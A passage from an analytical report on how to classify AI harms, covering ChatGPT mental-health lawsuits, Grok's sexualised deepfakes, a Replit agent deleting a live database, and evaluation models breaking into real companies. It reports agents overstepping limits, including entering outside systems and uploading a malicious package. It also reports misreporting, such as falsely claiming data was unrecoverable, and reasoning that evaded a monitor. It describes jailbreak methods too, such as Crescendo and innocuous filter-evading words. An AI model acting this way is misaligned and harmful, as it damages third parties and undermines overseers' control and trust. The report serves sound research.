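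The rest of the conversation can help show whether a request is really for a story. Suppose that one in 1,000 people who ask for a scene about suicide is in danger, and that half of those in danger have already mentioned suicidal thoughts of their own, compared with one in 200 of the others. By Bayes' rule, someone who has mentioned such thoughts then has about a 9 per cent chance of being in danger, roughly 90 times the starting figure. A developer could reasonably let the chatbot write the scene for most people but make it much more careful with this group. Some novelists with a history of depression would be refused unnecessarily, but that harm is small compared with a death.

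### Long conversations

A chatbot can use the context in this way only if it remains careful throughout a long conversation, and ChatGPT did not do so reliably. In *Helping people when they need it most*, published the day the Raines sued, OpenAI acknowledged that its safeguards work better in short exchanges and that parts of a model's safety training may degrade as a conversation grows. For example, ChatGPT might correctly recommend a suicide hotline when someone first mentions intent, but give an answer that breaks its rules after many more messages.

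One plausible explanation is that a model bases each reply on the whole conversation so far, and hundreds of friendly, accommodating replies may outweigh what it learnt from training on mostly short exchanges. Attackers can exploit this with Crescendo, a jailbreak that Microsoft researchers described in 2024. It starts with harmless questions and moves towards a forbidden one in small steps, building on the model's own answers. A person in distress can lead a conversation in much the same way without planning to.

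A long conversation would be riskier than a short one even if the safeguards did not degrade. If each reply has an independent probability *p* of breaking the rules, the probability of at least one failure in *n* replies is 1 − (1 − *p*)ⁿ. At one failure per 1,000 replies, the risk is about 1 per cent over ten replies and 63 per cent over 1,000. If *p* rises as the conversation continues, as OpenAI's account suggests, the total risk grows faster. A developer who tests only single replies will miss both effects.

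Earlier in August 2025, before the lawsuit, OpenAI admitted that GPT-4o had sometimes failed to recognise signs of delusion or emotional dependency, and it added reminders to take breaks during long sessions. In September it introduced parental controls, including safety notifications about teenagers' use. These controls don't protect adults, who are a large share of those allegedly harmed. Five of the eight cases in the motion to coordinate the California suits concern deaths, and only two of the five people who died were under 18, according to The Volokh Conspiracy's *The 12 Cases Consolidated as ChatGPT Product Liability Cases* (2026).

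In October 2025, OpenAI updated its main model with advice from clinicians and began sending some sensitive conversations to safer models. OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT responses in sensitive conversations* reports that the update cut replies that fell short of its standards by 65 to 80 per cent. The Decoder's *OpenAI tightens ChatGPT safeguards for mental health conversations* notes that the company also put the model's reliability in long, difficult conversations at over 95 per cent. That figure does not give the failure rate in normal traffic, because OpenAI built its new tests for mental health and emotional reliance around cases that its existing models handled badly, according to its *Addendum to GPT-5 System Card*.

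By February 2026, OpenAI was simulating extended conversations about mental health to find failures, according to *An update on our mental health-related work* (2026). The company's *Helping ChatGPT better recognize context in sensitive conversations* (2026) announced a further update in May, meant to detect risk that emerges gradually. Quantum Zeitgeist's *OpenAI Improves ChatGPT to Recognize Harmful Intent Over Time* reports that safe responses improved by 50 per cent in OpenAI's internal tests of long conversations about suicide or self-harm.

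OpenAI's tests measure what its models write, so they cannot show whether fewer people came to harm. One of the newer lawsuits concerns Mathias Habib, a 15-year-old from Lebanon who died by suicide in April 2026, after most of these changes. His family alleges that he asked ChatGPT in late March whether he should kill himself, and that it neither ended the conversation nor alerted emergency services. According to the complaint, as reported in IT-Online's *New lawsuits allege OpenAI negligence* (2026), he had no history of mental health problems. If the allegations are accurate, the 2025 changes did not prevent every serious failure, but a single case cannot show whether failures became rarer.

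Some of the remedies also reduce privacy. Notifying a parent reveals information from a conversation that a teenager thought was private, and a teenager who expects this may move to a chatbot without such alerts. OpenAI's planned "trusted contact" feature avoids part of the problem by letting adults choose who is told about them. OpenAI opposes a legal duty to go further. Field (2026) reports in *OpenAI Says It's Not A Therapist In Canadian Shooting Suits* that the company argued in November 2026 that it should not have to warn the authorities about credible threats of violence as psychotherapists do. That dispute is about harm to other people, but it also raises the question of what a chatbot is. Ryan McBain of RAND, a research organisation, told Fortune (2025) that it is ambiguous whether chatbots provide treatment, advice or companionship.

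### Delusions

In March 2025, Altman and other OpenAI leaders received many puzzling emails from people who said ChatGPT understood them in a way no one ever had and was explaining the mysteries of the universe. The Star's *What OpenAI did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality* (2025) describes the emails as one of the first signs of trouble. They arrived a month before the April update, so withdrawing that update could not have fixed the whole problem.

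Many of the later suits concern delusion. The coordinated California cases include claims that the chatbot reinforced delusional beliefs and contributed to users' psychological decline, according to National Law Review's *California Superior Court Consolidates Product Liability Actions Against OpenAI* (2026). Mariah Hill and Garrett Works, who sued in October 2026, allege that months of psychological manipulation by ChatGPT gave them "AI-induced psychosis", which is not a recognised diagnosis. Their claims may be harder to win in some states because they describe mental rather than bodily injury. In a 2025 case about online gambling, a federal court held that New York law requires physical injury for product liability.

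Stein-Erik Soelberg killed his mother, Suzanne Adams, and then himself in August 2025. Both estates have sued, alleging that ChatGPT fed his delusions, including a belief that she was spying on him. In April 2026 a federal judge allowed the suit by Soelberg's estate to continue alongside the suit over his mother's death. According to Legal Newsline's *OpenAI can’t pull plug on family’s suit claiming ChatGPT provoked murder-suicide*, the judge reasoned that ChatGPT might have caused one death and not the other. The judge did not decide whether it had caused either.

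A person with a delusion usually doesn't need to get round a safeguard. They say what they believe, and the chatbot agrees because training has made it agreeable. OpenAI can hardly call this a jailbreak, so an argument like the one it made about Raine's invented character would be weaker. But causation may be harder to prove. Someone in the early stages of psychosis may sleep less, withdraw from friends and become absorbed in a private theory, all of which leave more time for a chatbot. Heavy use can therefore be an early symptom of the illness, a possible cause of it, or both.

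### How many users are affected

In October 2025, OpenAI estimated that 0.07 per cent of its weekly users showed possible signs of psychosis or mania, 0.15 per cent showed signs of potential suicidal planning or intent, and another 0.15 per cent showed heightened emotional attachment to ChatGPT. ChatGPT had about 800 million weekly users at the time, so the first group would be about 560,000 people and the other two about 1.2 million each. The groups may overlap, so adding them could overstate the total.

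The estimates come from the text of conversations, without clinical interviews, and rare conditions are hard to count this way. Suppose 70 in every 100,000 users show signs of psychosis or mania, and a detector finds 90 per cent of them while wrongly flagging only one in 1,000 other users. For every 100,000 users, it would flag 63 correctly and about 100 by mistake. A small change in the detector's settings could then halve or double the estimate. The detector would also miss anyone who hid their condition from ChatGPT.

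OpenAI's estimates measure how often users show signs of suicidal planning, not how many people ChatGPT made worse. In government surveys, about one American adult in 20 reports serious thoughts of suicide over a year. A product with hundreds of millions of users will have many suicidal people among them, some of whom turn to it because they are already in distress. At that scale, even a small failure rate matters. If ChatGPT gave a dangerous reply to one in 1,000 of the people showing signs of suicidal planning, that would be about 1,200 people a week.

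The same problem affects counts of deaths. At roughly the world average rate of nine suicides per 100,000 people a year, about 72,000 people in a population of 800 million would die by suicide each year even if ChatGPT had no effect. Some would have talked to it beforehand. Lawsuits and news reports cannot show whether ChatGPT raises or lowers that number. But a 1 per cent increase would mean about 720 more deaths a year, and it would be very hard to detect in national statistics.

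### Evidence on cause

In *How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Chatbot Use*, Fang, Liu and colleagues (2025), from MIT and OpenAI, report one of the largest trials of chatbot use and wellbeing. They randomly assigned 981 people to use ChatGPT for four weeks by text, with a neutral voice or with an engaging voice, and to discuss personal topics, impersonal topics or topics of their choice. The participants sent more than 300,000 messages.

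The voice versions at first seemed to limit loneliness and dependence better than text, but this advantage shrank among heavy users. People assigned to personal topics ended slightly lonelier than those who could talk about anything, though they tended to be less emotionally dependent on the chatbot. Across all groups, people who used ChatGPT more each day were lonelier and more dependent on it, and socialized less with other people.

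The link with heavy use is the trial's best-known result and also the hardest to explain, because the researchers assigned the type of chatbot and the topic at random but let participants decide how much to use it beyond a daily minimum. Lonely people may have chosen to talk to it more. The trial also had no group without a chatbot, so it cannot show whether using one is better or worse than using none. It was far too small to study psychosis. OpenAI estimated that 0.07 per cent of users show signs of it in a given week, so a sample of 981 would be expected to include less than one such person.

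The three-week trial by Ibrahim and colleagues included people who used no chatbot. It found small effects on social satisfaction, which make some harm to wellbeing more plausible but do not show that a chatbot can cause a psychiatric illness.

The most relevant work on illness itself comes from hospitals. In *Potentially Harmful Consequences of Artificial Intelligence (AI) Chatbot Use Among Patients With Mental Illness*, Olsen, Reinecke-Tellefsen and Østergaard (2026) searched the electronic records of nearly 54,000 psychiatric patients in Denmark for mentions of chatbots. They found 38 patients whose chatbot use appeared to have harmed them, most often by worsening their delusions. Others had worsening suicidal thoughts or eating disorders.

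The true number could be much higher than 38, because the search could find only patients whose clinicians had heard about their chatbot use and recorded it. But the records cannot show how these patients would have fared without the chatbot, because they contain no comparison group. People have long incorporated new technology, including radio, television and the internet, into their delusions. A causal role is still plausible, because a chatbot, unlike a television, replies and can elaborate on the belief.

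OpenAI could run a much stronger study than any hospital could, because ChatGPT has enough users for the very large trials that rare conditions require. OpenAI could introduce a new safeguard to randomly chosen users first and compare their outcomes with those of users who did not have it yet. It would still need medical records and consent to learn about users' health outside ChatGPT. It would also be hard to justify delaying a safeguard that OpenAI already believed to work.

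### Evidence that chatbots help

OpenAI says ChatGPT can be a supportive space in which people process their feelings, and that it can guide them towards friends, family or professional care. The best evidence that a chatbot can reduce distress comes from a trial of Therabot, a Dartmouth College chatbot that, unlike ChatGPT, was built for therapy. In *Randomized Trial of a Generative AI Chatbot for Mental Health Treatment*, Heinz, Mackin and colleagues (2025) recruited 210 adults with depression, anxiety or a high risk of an eating disorder, and gave some of them Therabot for four weeks while the rest stayed on a waiting list. Among people with depression, average scores on a 27-point symptom scale fell by 6.1 points with Therabot and 2.6 points on the waiting list.

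The researchers assigned people at random, so Therabot probably caused most of that difference. But a waiting list is a weak comparison, since people who receive anything new may feel better because they get attention and expect to improve. Staff also reviewed Therabot's messages and could step in when something went wrong. The results are therefore stronger evidence about specially built, supervised chatbots than about ChatGPT, which nobody supervises in this way.

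Some evidence suggests that unsupervised products help too. *Loneliness and suicide mitigation for students using GPT3-enabled chatbots* (Maples, Cerit and colleagues, 2024) surveyed 1,006 students who used the companion app Replika, and thirty of them said the app had stopped their suicidal thoughts. They may well be right, but the survey had no comparison group, and it could not include anyone who had died or who had quit the app because it made them feel worse.

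Benefits of this kind do not excuse a dangerous reply, but they affect what the safest response would be. Many people in distress have no therapist, or cannot reach one at night, so the alternative to a chatbot may be no help at all. Raine's family argues that OpenAI should have cut off conversations like his automatically. That would have ended both the alleged encouragement and the referrals to crisis services that OpenAI cites in its defence. Raine might also have turned to another chatbot, since OpenAI says he had already looked for information about suicide on at least one other AI platform. A trial with simulated patients could at least compare ending such a conversation with continuing it under stricter rules, and clinicians could judge which replies they would want a patient to receive.

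## Grok's sexualised images: users who misuse a working feature

In late December 2025 and early January 2026, people on the social network X had Grok, the chatbot from Elon Musk's company xAI, edit photographs of real people to show them undressed or in sexual poses. Most of the people pictured were women, and some were children. These users harmed other people, unlike in the Raine case, where the person who got round the chatbot's safeguards was the one who died.

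### What users could ask for

The fullest official account is the Office of the Privacy Commissioner of Canada's *Commissioner-initiated complaints concerning X Corp.’s and X.AI LLC’s compliance with PIPEDA* (2026), which reports findings under Canada's privacy law for businesses. Grok had been able to edit images on X since about April 2025, and a new model in July made it better at keeping a person's face recognisable. On 23 and 24 December, xAI added an "Edit Image" button to pictures on X, including pictures other people had posted. Users could also tag @Grok under a post and type a request. Grok replied in the same thread, where the result was public by default. Most of the reported abuse happened through tagging.

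Some requests were very plain, such as "put her in a bikini" and "remove her clothes", according to a news report carried by LexisNexis. xAI's rules prohibited sexualising children and depicting people "in a pornographic manner", and its filters looked for words such as "child". The companies told the Canadian commissioner that "adversarial users" had got round the safeguards with harmless-sounding words such as "paint" and "floss". BetaKit's *Elon Musk’s X continues to violate Canadian privacy law with Grok deepfakes* shows that "floss" could produce an image of a young woman in a bikini made of dental floss.

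The New York Times (2026) conservatively estimated that at least 41 per cent of Grok's image posts over nine days, or 1.8 million, probably contained sexualised images of women. The Independent reported that the Center for Countering Digital Hate, a non-profit, took a random sample of 20,000 from the 4.6 million images that Grok produced over 11 days. According to The Decoder, the center classed 12,995 of the sample as sexualised with the help of AI, which scales up to about 3 million images, or 190 a minute. It also estimated that about 23,000 images appeared to show children.

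With a sample that large, chance could shift the estimate of 3 million by only about 30,000 either way. The figure for children is less certain, because it implies only about 100 such images in the sample, so chance could shift it by a fifth. Mistakes in classifying the images could affect both figures more than chance does. Neither total is the number of victims, because some images may show invented people or people who had agreed, and one woman may appear in hundreds.

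AI Forensics, another non-profit, looked at over 20,000 images from the week to 1 January. More than half showed people in minimal attire, and 81 per cent of those people were women, according to Computer Weekly's *Ofcom begins investigation of explicit image generation on Grok*. About 2 per cent of all the images showed someone who seemed to be 18 or younger.

### Restrictions and rulings

xAI and X began investigating on 28 December, the day the @Grok account apologised for a sexualised image of two girls. On 8 January, xAI limited image generation through that account to paying users and blocked it from making sexualised images of identifiable people. It extended the block to the rest of Grok on 14 January. X said at the time that the restriction would apply where such images are illegal, according to IT Brief UK's *Ofcom probes X over Grok deepfake sexual imagery risk* (2026).

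These measures probably had some effect. By 13 and 14 January, only about 10 per cent of the images AI Forensics sampled showed people in minimal attire. In March, X told the Office of the Privacy Commissioner of Canada that "unwanted sexual content violations by Grok" had fallen by about half, but it did not give the original number. Reuters found that Grok still made sexualised images of people even when users said the subjects had not consented, according to *UK regulator reviews X’s compliance as Grok faces new restrictions* (2026).

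A Dutch court was the first of the bodies discussed here to rule. Offlimits, a Dutch centre for online abuse, sued X and xAI in February. xAI argued that it could not stop all abuse and should not be penalised for the actions of malicious users, according to Cyprus Mail's *Dutch court rules against Grok over AI generated undressing images* (2026). But a demonstration on 9 March showed that Grok could still undress people in photographs. On 26 March the court banned both companies from generating or distributing images that undress Dutch residents without their explicit consent. Golunova's *The Amsterdam District Court issued an immediate ban on Grok-generated sexual deepfakes* (2026) explains that the companies had failed to show that their safeguards worked, and the court held them responsible for preventing unlawful images even though users type the prompts. The penalty for disobeying is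 €100,000 a day, up to €10 million.

In June, the Canadian commissioner found that both companies had broken the law by using people's personal information for sexualised deepfakes (realistic fake images) without valid consent. The commissioner recommended suspending the image tool until the companies could show their safeguards were sufficient. The companies refused but agreed to independent audits and quarterly reports. BetaKit notes that the commissioner has no power to force them to comply.

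The larger European cases have moved more slowly. Ofcom, Britain's online safety regulator, opened an investigation in January and narrowed it in October to X's duties on illegal content. It had made no finding by then, according to Ofcom's *Investigation into X Internet Unlimited Company and its compliance with duties* (2026). The European Commission opened a case in January under the Digital Services Act, which requires very large platforms to assess and reduce the risks they create. That case was still pending on 3 December, when Vergnolle (2026) pointed out in *Grok is a Make-or-Break Test for the EU’s Digital Services Act* that none of X's three annual risk reports mentioned Grok. Ireland's Data Protection Commission (2026) also began an inquiry in February.

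### Three kinds of misuse

The users meant harm, but they did not attack Grok. Nobody stole its data, altered the model or took it offline, so the case falls outside Lin and colleagues' definition of security. It also falls outside a definition of safety that covers only unintended harm, if the intention that counts is the user's. Confidentiality was intact in the technical sense, because many of the photographs were already public and Grok invented what they did not show. Under privacy law, however, the Canadian commissioner held that a fake image of an identifiable person is that person's personal information. Misuse therefore needs its own category, for users who use a system to harm others or break its rules, whether or not they bypass a safeguard. Who could have prevented the harm depends on why the system allowed it.

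Sometimes a feature allows harm while working as designed. A request to put a woman in a bikini may not have broken xAI's rules, since a picture of someone in a bikini is not necessarily pornographic. If so, no safeguard failed and there was no bug to fix. xAI could have prevented the harm by not letting Grok change the clothes of real people. X could have left the edit button off strangers' photographs, or stopped Grok from posting the results in public.

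A safeguard can also exist and fail without any effort from the user. Reuters' testers did not disguise what they wanted, and the word "floss" does little to disguise a request. Such requests still count as jailbreaks, so xAI's talk of circumvention is not exactly wrong, but it implies more skill than users needed. This kind of failure was the easiest for the developer to prevent, because staff could have tried the obvious requests before release. In its privacy assessment of Grok, xAI had anticipated realistic images for sexual exploitation and blackmail, yet it rated the periodic generation of sexualised deepfakes a low risk and did not consider that large numbers of users might make them. It did not assess the @Grok account separately, on the grounds that the account was only another way to reach existing services.

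A determined user may instead spend days working out a prompt that defeats a reasonably good safeguard. The developer can make this harder but probably can't rule it out, as Anthropic concluded about its own models. The user is then more responsible, and prevention depends more on whoever can stop the image from spreading. But a jailbreak soon becomes easy to repeat if people use it in public. On X, the prompt appeared in the same thread as the picture, so anyone could copy it. Keeping the working prompts secret until xAI had a fix would therefore have protected few people.

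### Patching, removal, moderation and prosecution

NVIDIA's framework treats deliberate misuse as a security matter, while the International AI Safety Report puts malicious use under safety. The Grok case can fit either category, but each suggests a different remedy.

Security staff look for an adversary and a bypass, then block both. xAI and X described much of their response in these terms. They refined their classifiers, searched for violating content and suspended the accounts of repeat or serious offenders. These measures are a sensible response to jailbreaks but do little about requests that the rules allow. Blocking individual words also lets users switch to words that are not yet blocked, and even a filter that stops 99 per cent of a million abusive requests lets 10,000 through.

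Product safety engineers would ask what misuse the supplier could have foreseen. The ISO/IEC guide puts design changes ahead of guards and warnings. The Canadian commissioner reasoned similarly that, with safeguards in place from the start, the companies could have offered image editing at a comparable cost and with comparable benefits. This approach can justify removing the feature altogether, but people who only want to tidy up holiday photographs would lose it too. A narrower design could allow changes to backgrounds and lighting but block changes to any real person's clothes. Some clothes shops would miss being able to make those changes, but that seems a minor drawback.

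Since the start of December 2026, the EU's AI Act has prohibited systems that generate non-consensual intimate images or child sexual abuse material. The ban covers systems sold for that purpose and systems sold without reasonable measures to prevent it, according to the Law Society of Ireland's *EU bodies agree ban on ‘nudification’ apps* (2026). The second part could apply to a general tool such as Grok. Because the measures need only be "reasonable", a developer would seem to comply even if a determined attacker defeated its sound safeguards. The Amsterdam order is stricter, since it stops X from offering Grok on its platform while anyone can exploit it to make illegal images. Few image models could meet that condition if a court read it literally. Vergnolle questions whether adding new provisions is better than enforcing existing rules more vigorously.

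Moderation begins only once an image exists. Ofcom (2026) warned technology firms in September that they had weeks left to put measures in place to stop illegal intimate images from spreading. Removing posts can limit the audience, but a system that waits for complaints may miss many of them. By 6 March, X had removed 126 posts after reports from users in Canada. That number isn't directly comparable with the worldwide estimates, because it covers one country and only posts that X judged abusive, but it is very small for a country where X had about 8.8 million daily users. Moderators on X also never see an image that someone makes in the separate Grok app and emails to the victim's employer. Ofcom could not investigate image creation in that app, because the Online Safety Act has gaps in how it covers chatbots. Ofcom reported in October that it had to rely on persuading xAI, since renamed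 SpaceXAI, to restrict the app.

Prosecuting users is in principle the best remedy for deliberate misuse, because it targets the people who meant the harm. X says it reported some users to the police. But police cannot investigate millions of images one by one, and many users are anonymous or live abroad. Criminal investigators can also investigate the company, as they did in France when they raided X's Paris offices. *EU Opens Formal Investigation Into X Over Grok’s Sexualised AI Deepfakes* (European Business Magazine, 2026) lists the raid among the parallel actions.

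### Harm to people who never used Grok

Daisy Dixon told the BBC that she felt "humiliated" after people repeatedly used Grok to undress her in images, according to Business & Human Rights Resource Centre's *UK media watchdog opens formal investigation into X*. The Office of the Privacy Commissioner of Canada lists psychological harm, reputational damage, job loss and sextortion (blackmail with sexual images) among the risks to people shown in such images.

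Humiliation is a form of distress, and it becomes psychological harm in the sense used here if it lasts. It probably often does, because deleting a post does not delete the copies, and a woman in one of these pictures cannot know which of her colleagues have seen it. Knowing that the picture is fake may be little comfort if other people believe it or enjoy it anyway. The cause should also be easier to trace than in the lawsuits over delusion, because the harm comes from an image somebody made on a particular day rather than from months of conversation. Establishing how badly each person suffered still takes evidence from that person, which the estimates of how many images were made do not provide.

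The people in the images had not accepted Grok's terms and could not avoid the harm by closing an account. Some had not posted the original photograph. X and xAI told the Canadian commissioner that they had no process for obtaining consent from the people shown, and that users "bear primary responsibility" for what they generate. The commissioner replied that the companies were accountable too, because they collected the photographs and ran the tool as a business. The European Commission's case includes "serious negative consequences to physical and mental well-being" (*Commission investigates Grok and X's recommender systems under the Digital Services Act*, 2026), wording that does not limit the inquiry to users.

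A developer could easily overlook this harm in its own data. The user who asked for the picture got it, and might well have rated the response positively. OpenAI can search conversations for signs that the user is in distress, but the woman in an edited photograph has had no conversation with Grok. The developer will hear from her only if she finds out about the image and has somewhere to report it, and a complaint form that requires an account would stop some victims from reporting.

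## AI agents that did damage no one asked for

The people who misused Grok asked for the images it made. AI agents can also do damage that nobody requested, because they carry out many steps on their own, any of which may be destructive. This happened in July 2025 to Jason Lemkin, the founder of SaaStr, a community for people in the software business, while he was trying a coding agent from Replit.

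### The Replit deletion

Lemkin's project was under a freeze, so the agent was not supposed to change anything in the live system. It also had instructions to show every proposed change before making it, according to SFist (2025). The agent deleted the live database anyway. Fortune (2025) reports that the database held records on more than 1,200 executives and over 1,190 companies. The agent then told Lemkin that he could not restore the data, but he recovered it with the ordinary restore function, as he confirmed in posts reproduced by LatestLY.

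When asked for an explanation, the agent wrote that it had "panicked", a word that news reports repeated widely. Its explanation is poor evidence of the cause, because a model can generate a plausible account of its mistakes without any record of what produced them. The agent had also just been wrong about whether the data could be restored.

Replit's chief executive, Amjad Masad, called the deletion unacceptable and offered Lemkin a refund. Within days the company began automatically separating customers' development databases from their live ones. It also improved its restore function and started work on a mode that lets the agent discuss a project but not change it.

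This was a safety failure by Lin and colleagues' definitions, because nobody attacked the system. Separating the databases also helps against prompt injection, because an injected instruction cannot make an agent delete live data it has no access to. The freeze, by contrast, worked only if the agent complied. The ISO/IEC guide's preference for design changes over warnings was written with people in mind, but it seems just as sound for software that may not follow instructions.

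### Models that entered real systems during tests

Before releasing a model, developers often test how well it can hack. In a common exercise, called capture the flag, the model has to break into a fictional organisation's computers and find a hidden piece of information. In September 2026, Anthropic published an alignment assessment of four such exercises in which Claude models entered real organisations' systems. Irregular, an outside testing company, had built the test environments. Anthropic told the models that they were in a simulation without internet access, but a misconfiguration had left them connected to the internet. Anthropic had also set no limits on where the models could look and had switched off the safeguards that normally block hacking.

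Claude Opus 4.7 failed to find the flag in its fictional target, then came across a real company with a nearly identical name. It attacked that company in four runs. In the worst run, it downloaded users' data and deleted an account.

Claude Mythos 5 uploaded a malicious package to PyPI, the public repository that most software written in Python is installed from. It spent most of the session trying to open an account there, and at one point looked for money to pay for a phone number. PyPI removed the package within an hour, but 15 outside systems had already installed it. Anthropic believes all 15 belonged to security companies that deliberately install new packages to inspect them. Even so, Mythos 5 got into one company's live database.

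The third, an internal research model, lost its target when the test machine shut down on schedule. It broke into unrelated systems nearby and stopped after recognising a real company's name. The fourth, an early version of Claude Opus 4.6, accidentally made its target unreachable in January 2026. It tried to abandon the task eight times, but the command to do so didn't work. It then entered a third party's system and read one person's personal information.

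Anthropic changed its judgement of these events within six weeks. Its *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations*, published on 30 July 2026, called the first three closer to an operational failure than an alignment failure, because the models' written reasoning mostly described the targets as part of the exercise. By September, the company had concluded that the behaviour was misaligned. It identified two faults: biased reasoning, which favoured whatever reading of the evidence let the task continue, and recklessness. It found no attempt at concealment and no goal beyond the assigned task.

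The main evidence comes from experiments on the records of the runs. Researchers showed fresh copies of Mythos 5 the information it had received during the incident, one piece at a time, and asked whether each piece came from a real or a simulated system. The copies judged 79 per cent of it likely to be real. During the incident, Mythos 5 had clearly said that its surroundings were real for only about 1 per cent of its actions. Part of that gap arises because the researchers asked the copies directly, whereas nobody had asked Mythos 5. But this cannot explain the whole gap, because Mythos 5's reasoning had explicitly called the surroundings simulated in 72 per cent of cases.

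In another experiment, the researchers replayed the run from just before Mythos 5 committed to the upload and added evidence that the internet was real. The share of replays in which the model noted that the internet might be real rose from about 11 to 88 per cent, but it still went ahead with the upload in roughly 45 per cent of replays, about as often as before. Telling it unambiguously that it had reached the public internet did stop it from uploading the package by the original route.

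Replays differ from real runs, and a model's written reasoning may not reveal what drives its behaviour. Anthropic is also assessing its own product, though it has commissioned an independent investigation from METR, a group that evaluates AI models.

Similar tests went wrong at other developers. On 5 August, Reuters' *Meta AI model hacks another company during testing* (2026) reported that Meta had confirmed the incident. CNN, quoted by Willison (2026), identified the model as Muse Spark and reported Meta's explanation that a misconfiguration by Irregular had let it reach the internet. In September, Google confirmed that Gemini had entered three companies' systems during a test by Irregular in May. Reuters' *Gemini hacked 3 companies in first known autonomous breakout by Google's AI* (2026) reported that Gemini had treated those systems as within the scope of the test.

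Google says that Gemini stopped each time it recognised a real company, and that it "acted appropriately". Anthropic's research model had also stopped in one run, and the company at first found this encouraging. But when researchers replayed that run from the same point, the model stopped within ten actions in only 5.5 per cent of attempts. Although Gemini's three stops are better evidence than a single stop, replays would show how reliably it stops.

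Models can also reach outside systems without a misconfiguration. In July, OpenAI disclosed that its models had used a previously unknown vulnerability to leave a sealed test environment and enter the systems of Hugging Face, a platform that hosts AI models and data. According to its *Incident Report*, the UK's AI Security Institute deliberately gave its test agents internet access, and the agents then took unsanctioned action against real people and organisations.

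### Three views of the same incident

The outside organisation, the developer and the test operator each have reason to use a different label.

| Incident | Outside organisation | Developer | Test operator |
|---|---|---|---|
| Replit agent | Customer temporarily lost data, with no intruder | Safety failure: the agent overrode its instructions | No test, but the agent could reach live data |
| Opus 4.7 | Security breach: data copied and altered | Safety failure: the model did not check whether it had permission | Open internet; fictional target shared a real company's name |
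| Mythos 5 | Security breach at one company; malicious package on 15 systems | Safety failure, and the one that concerns Anthropic most | Open internet |
| Research model | Security breach: files copied | Safety failure, though the model eventually stopped | Open internet; target shut down during the test |
| Early Opus 4.6 | Security breach: personal information read, settings altered | Safety failure, though the model tried to quit | Open internet; quit command did not work |
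| Muse Spark | Security breach | Safety failure | Open internet |
| Gemini | Security breaches at three companies | Safety failure, although Google defends the model's conduct | Open internet |

For the outside organisations, the classification hardly depends on what was going on inside the model, because an intruder read their data without permission and in some cases changed it. Their security staff have to block the intruder's access, find out what it took, replace any exposed passwords and fix the weaknesses that let it in, as they would after a break-in by a person. Anthropic says Claude found no complex vulnerabilities in the first three cases, so a human intruder could probably have got in too.

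The developer is in the reverse position because its system did the harm. *Not All Anquan Is the Same* separates safety from security by the direction of harm. Under that distinction, the same event can be both a safety failure for Anthropic and a security breach for the company that Claude entered. Google's defence of Gemini is best read as a claim about what the model did after it gained access. Stopping was much better than continuing, but Gemini had already entered three companies without their consent.

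Irregular and the developers shared responsibility for the tests. Anthropic says the connection was open because of a misunderstanding between itself and Irregular, and that neither knew it was open. Anthropic believes that isolating the environments as intended would have prevented all four of its incidents. In a letter to Meta, the Office of Senator Blunt Rochester (2026) called such misconfigurations "unacceptable when the stakes are this high".

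However, a configuration error explains only how the models reached the internet. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (31 August 2026) attributes the incidents to both a failure of operational security and the models' own faults. The British case suggests that these are separate causes, because the institute had chosen to allow internet access and its agents still went beyond the task. Pinsent Masons' *UK security body confirms ‘unprompted’ cyber attacks by AI agents* reports that there were 19 instances of unsanctioned action and no known real-world harm, and that the institute is treating the case as "a serious security incident".

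An agent can also do unrequested harm without breaching anyone's security. Engadget's *Anthropic says its AI agents tried to break into government websites* describes another Anthropic test, in which Claude Haiku 4.5 was told to carry out example tasks on random web pages. It found a page about an unsolved murder in Philadelphia and submitted a false tip that it might have information about the case. The form was open to the public, so this was not an intrusion. The police had marked the tip as spam, but a more convincing one could have wasted detectives' time or directed suspicion at an innocent person.

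### Can a model be the adversary?

Lin and colleagues' definition of AI security depends on "intentional attacks". If the adversary has to be a human who means to harm the victim, none of the break-ins during tests was a security matter. That would seem odd to a company whose customer records had been copied, because its staff can see what happened to its systems but not what anyone intended.

The testers in these cases did intend a break-in, but at a fictional company. Suppose a business hires someone to test its locks and the tester breaks into the office next door by mistake. The neighbour has had a break-in even though nobody wished them harm. Lin and colleagues' definition can cover this if "intentional" describes the act of breaking in, but not if it describes a wish to hurt that particular victim. The connection between the intention and the victim is even weaker with the PyPI package,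 because neither the testers nor the model had chosen the security company whose database Mythos 5 entered.

A definition based on permission avoids the problem by counting any access that a system's owner has not authorised as an intrusion, whether it comes from a criminal, a confused tester or a model. The CVE definition already works in much the same way, since it depends on what a weakness allows and does not mention the motives of whoever exploits it.

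The best argument for treating the model as an adversary comes from Lin and colleagues' own example of Eve and the checksum. Eve computes a new checksum out of malice, but the check would fail just as surely if someone did the same for a harmless reason. A model trying hard to finish a task also looks for ways around whatever is stopping it, which random static never does. All four of Opus 4.7's runs ended up at the same real company, so the failure was repeatable in a way that accidents usually are not.

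Even rare failures become likely when a developer runs enough tests. Anthropic's first review found break-ins in six of 141,006 runs, or about one in 23,500. If later runs were independent and failed at the same rate, a developer that carried out another 100,000 would have about a 99 per cent chance of at least one more run with a break-in. An engineer who looked only at the average run would consider the system very reliable.

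Some of the models' behaviour would also defeat safeguards that assume good faith, whether the models were lying or sincerely mistaken. Anthropic tested whether one of its existing monitors, a program that reviews an agent's work, would have caught Mythos 5. The monitor flagged only about 1 per cent of the model's actions, because the model's written reasoning repeatedly described the environment as simulated. With that reasoning removed, it flagged about 50 per cent.

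In the British tests, Mythos 5 tried to get malicious code into a real software project and invented identities to press its maintainer to accept the code. In follow-up tests, researchers told the model that its target was a real person with no connection to the exercise. Kumari reports in *Anthropic's Mythos 5 ignored risks, targeted real GitHub project in test* that the model often acknowledged the possible harm and continued. Scientific American's *AI agents went rogue again* reports that the institute saw signs of "potentially deceptive behaviours".

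The same experiments also provide several good arguments against treating these agents as adversaries, who do not usually leave when told that entry is forbidden. In replays of the Opus 4.7 incident, the model acted against the real company's site about 69 per cent of the time. After researchers added a notice from the site saying that access was not permitted, this fell to about 23 per cent, and nearly all of that was reading without changing anything. A firm instruction from the test's operator reduced it to zero. When researchers gave the research model a way to end the task without penalty, it did so every time within four turns of losing its target. The early Opus 4.6 made eight requests to leave.

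The models had also been told to attack something. In *When AI doesn’t know the target is real*, written for the security company Sophos, McKerchar says that even OpenAI's case was more about containment than about an attacker. In McKerchar's view, calling the model an adversary makes a familiar engineering failure sound new and distracts from the dull work of sealing test environments.

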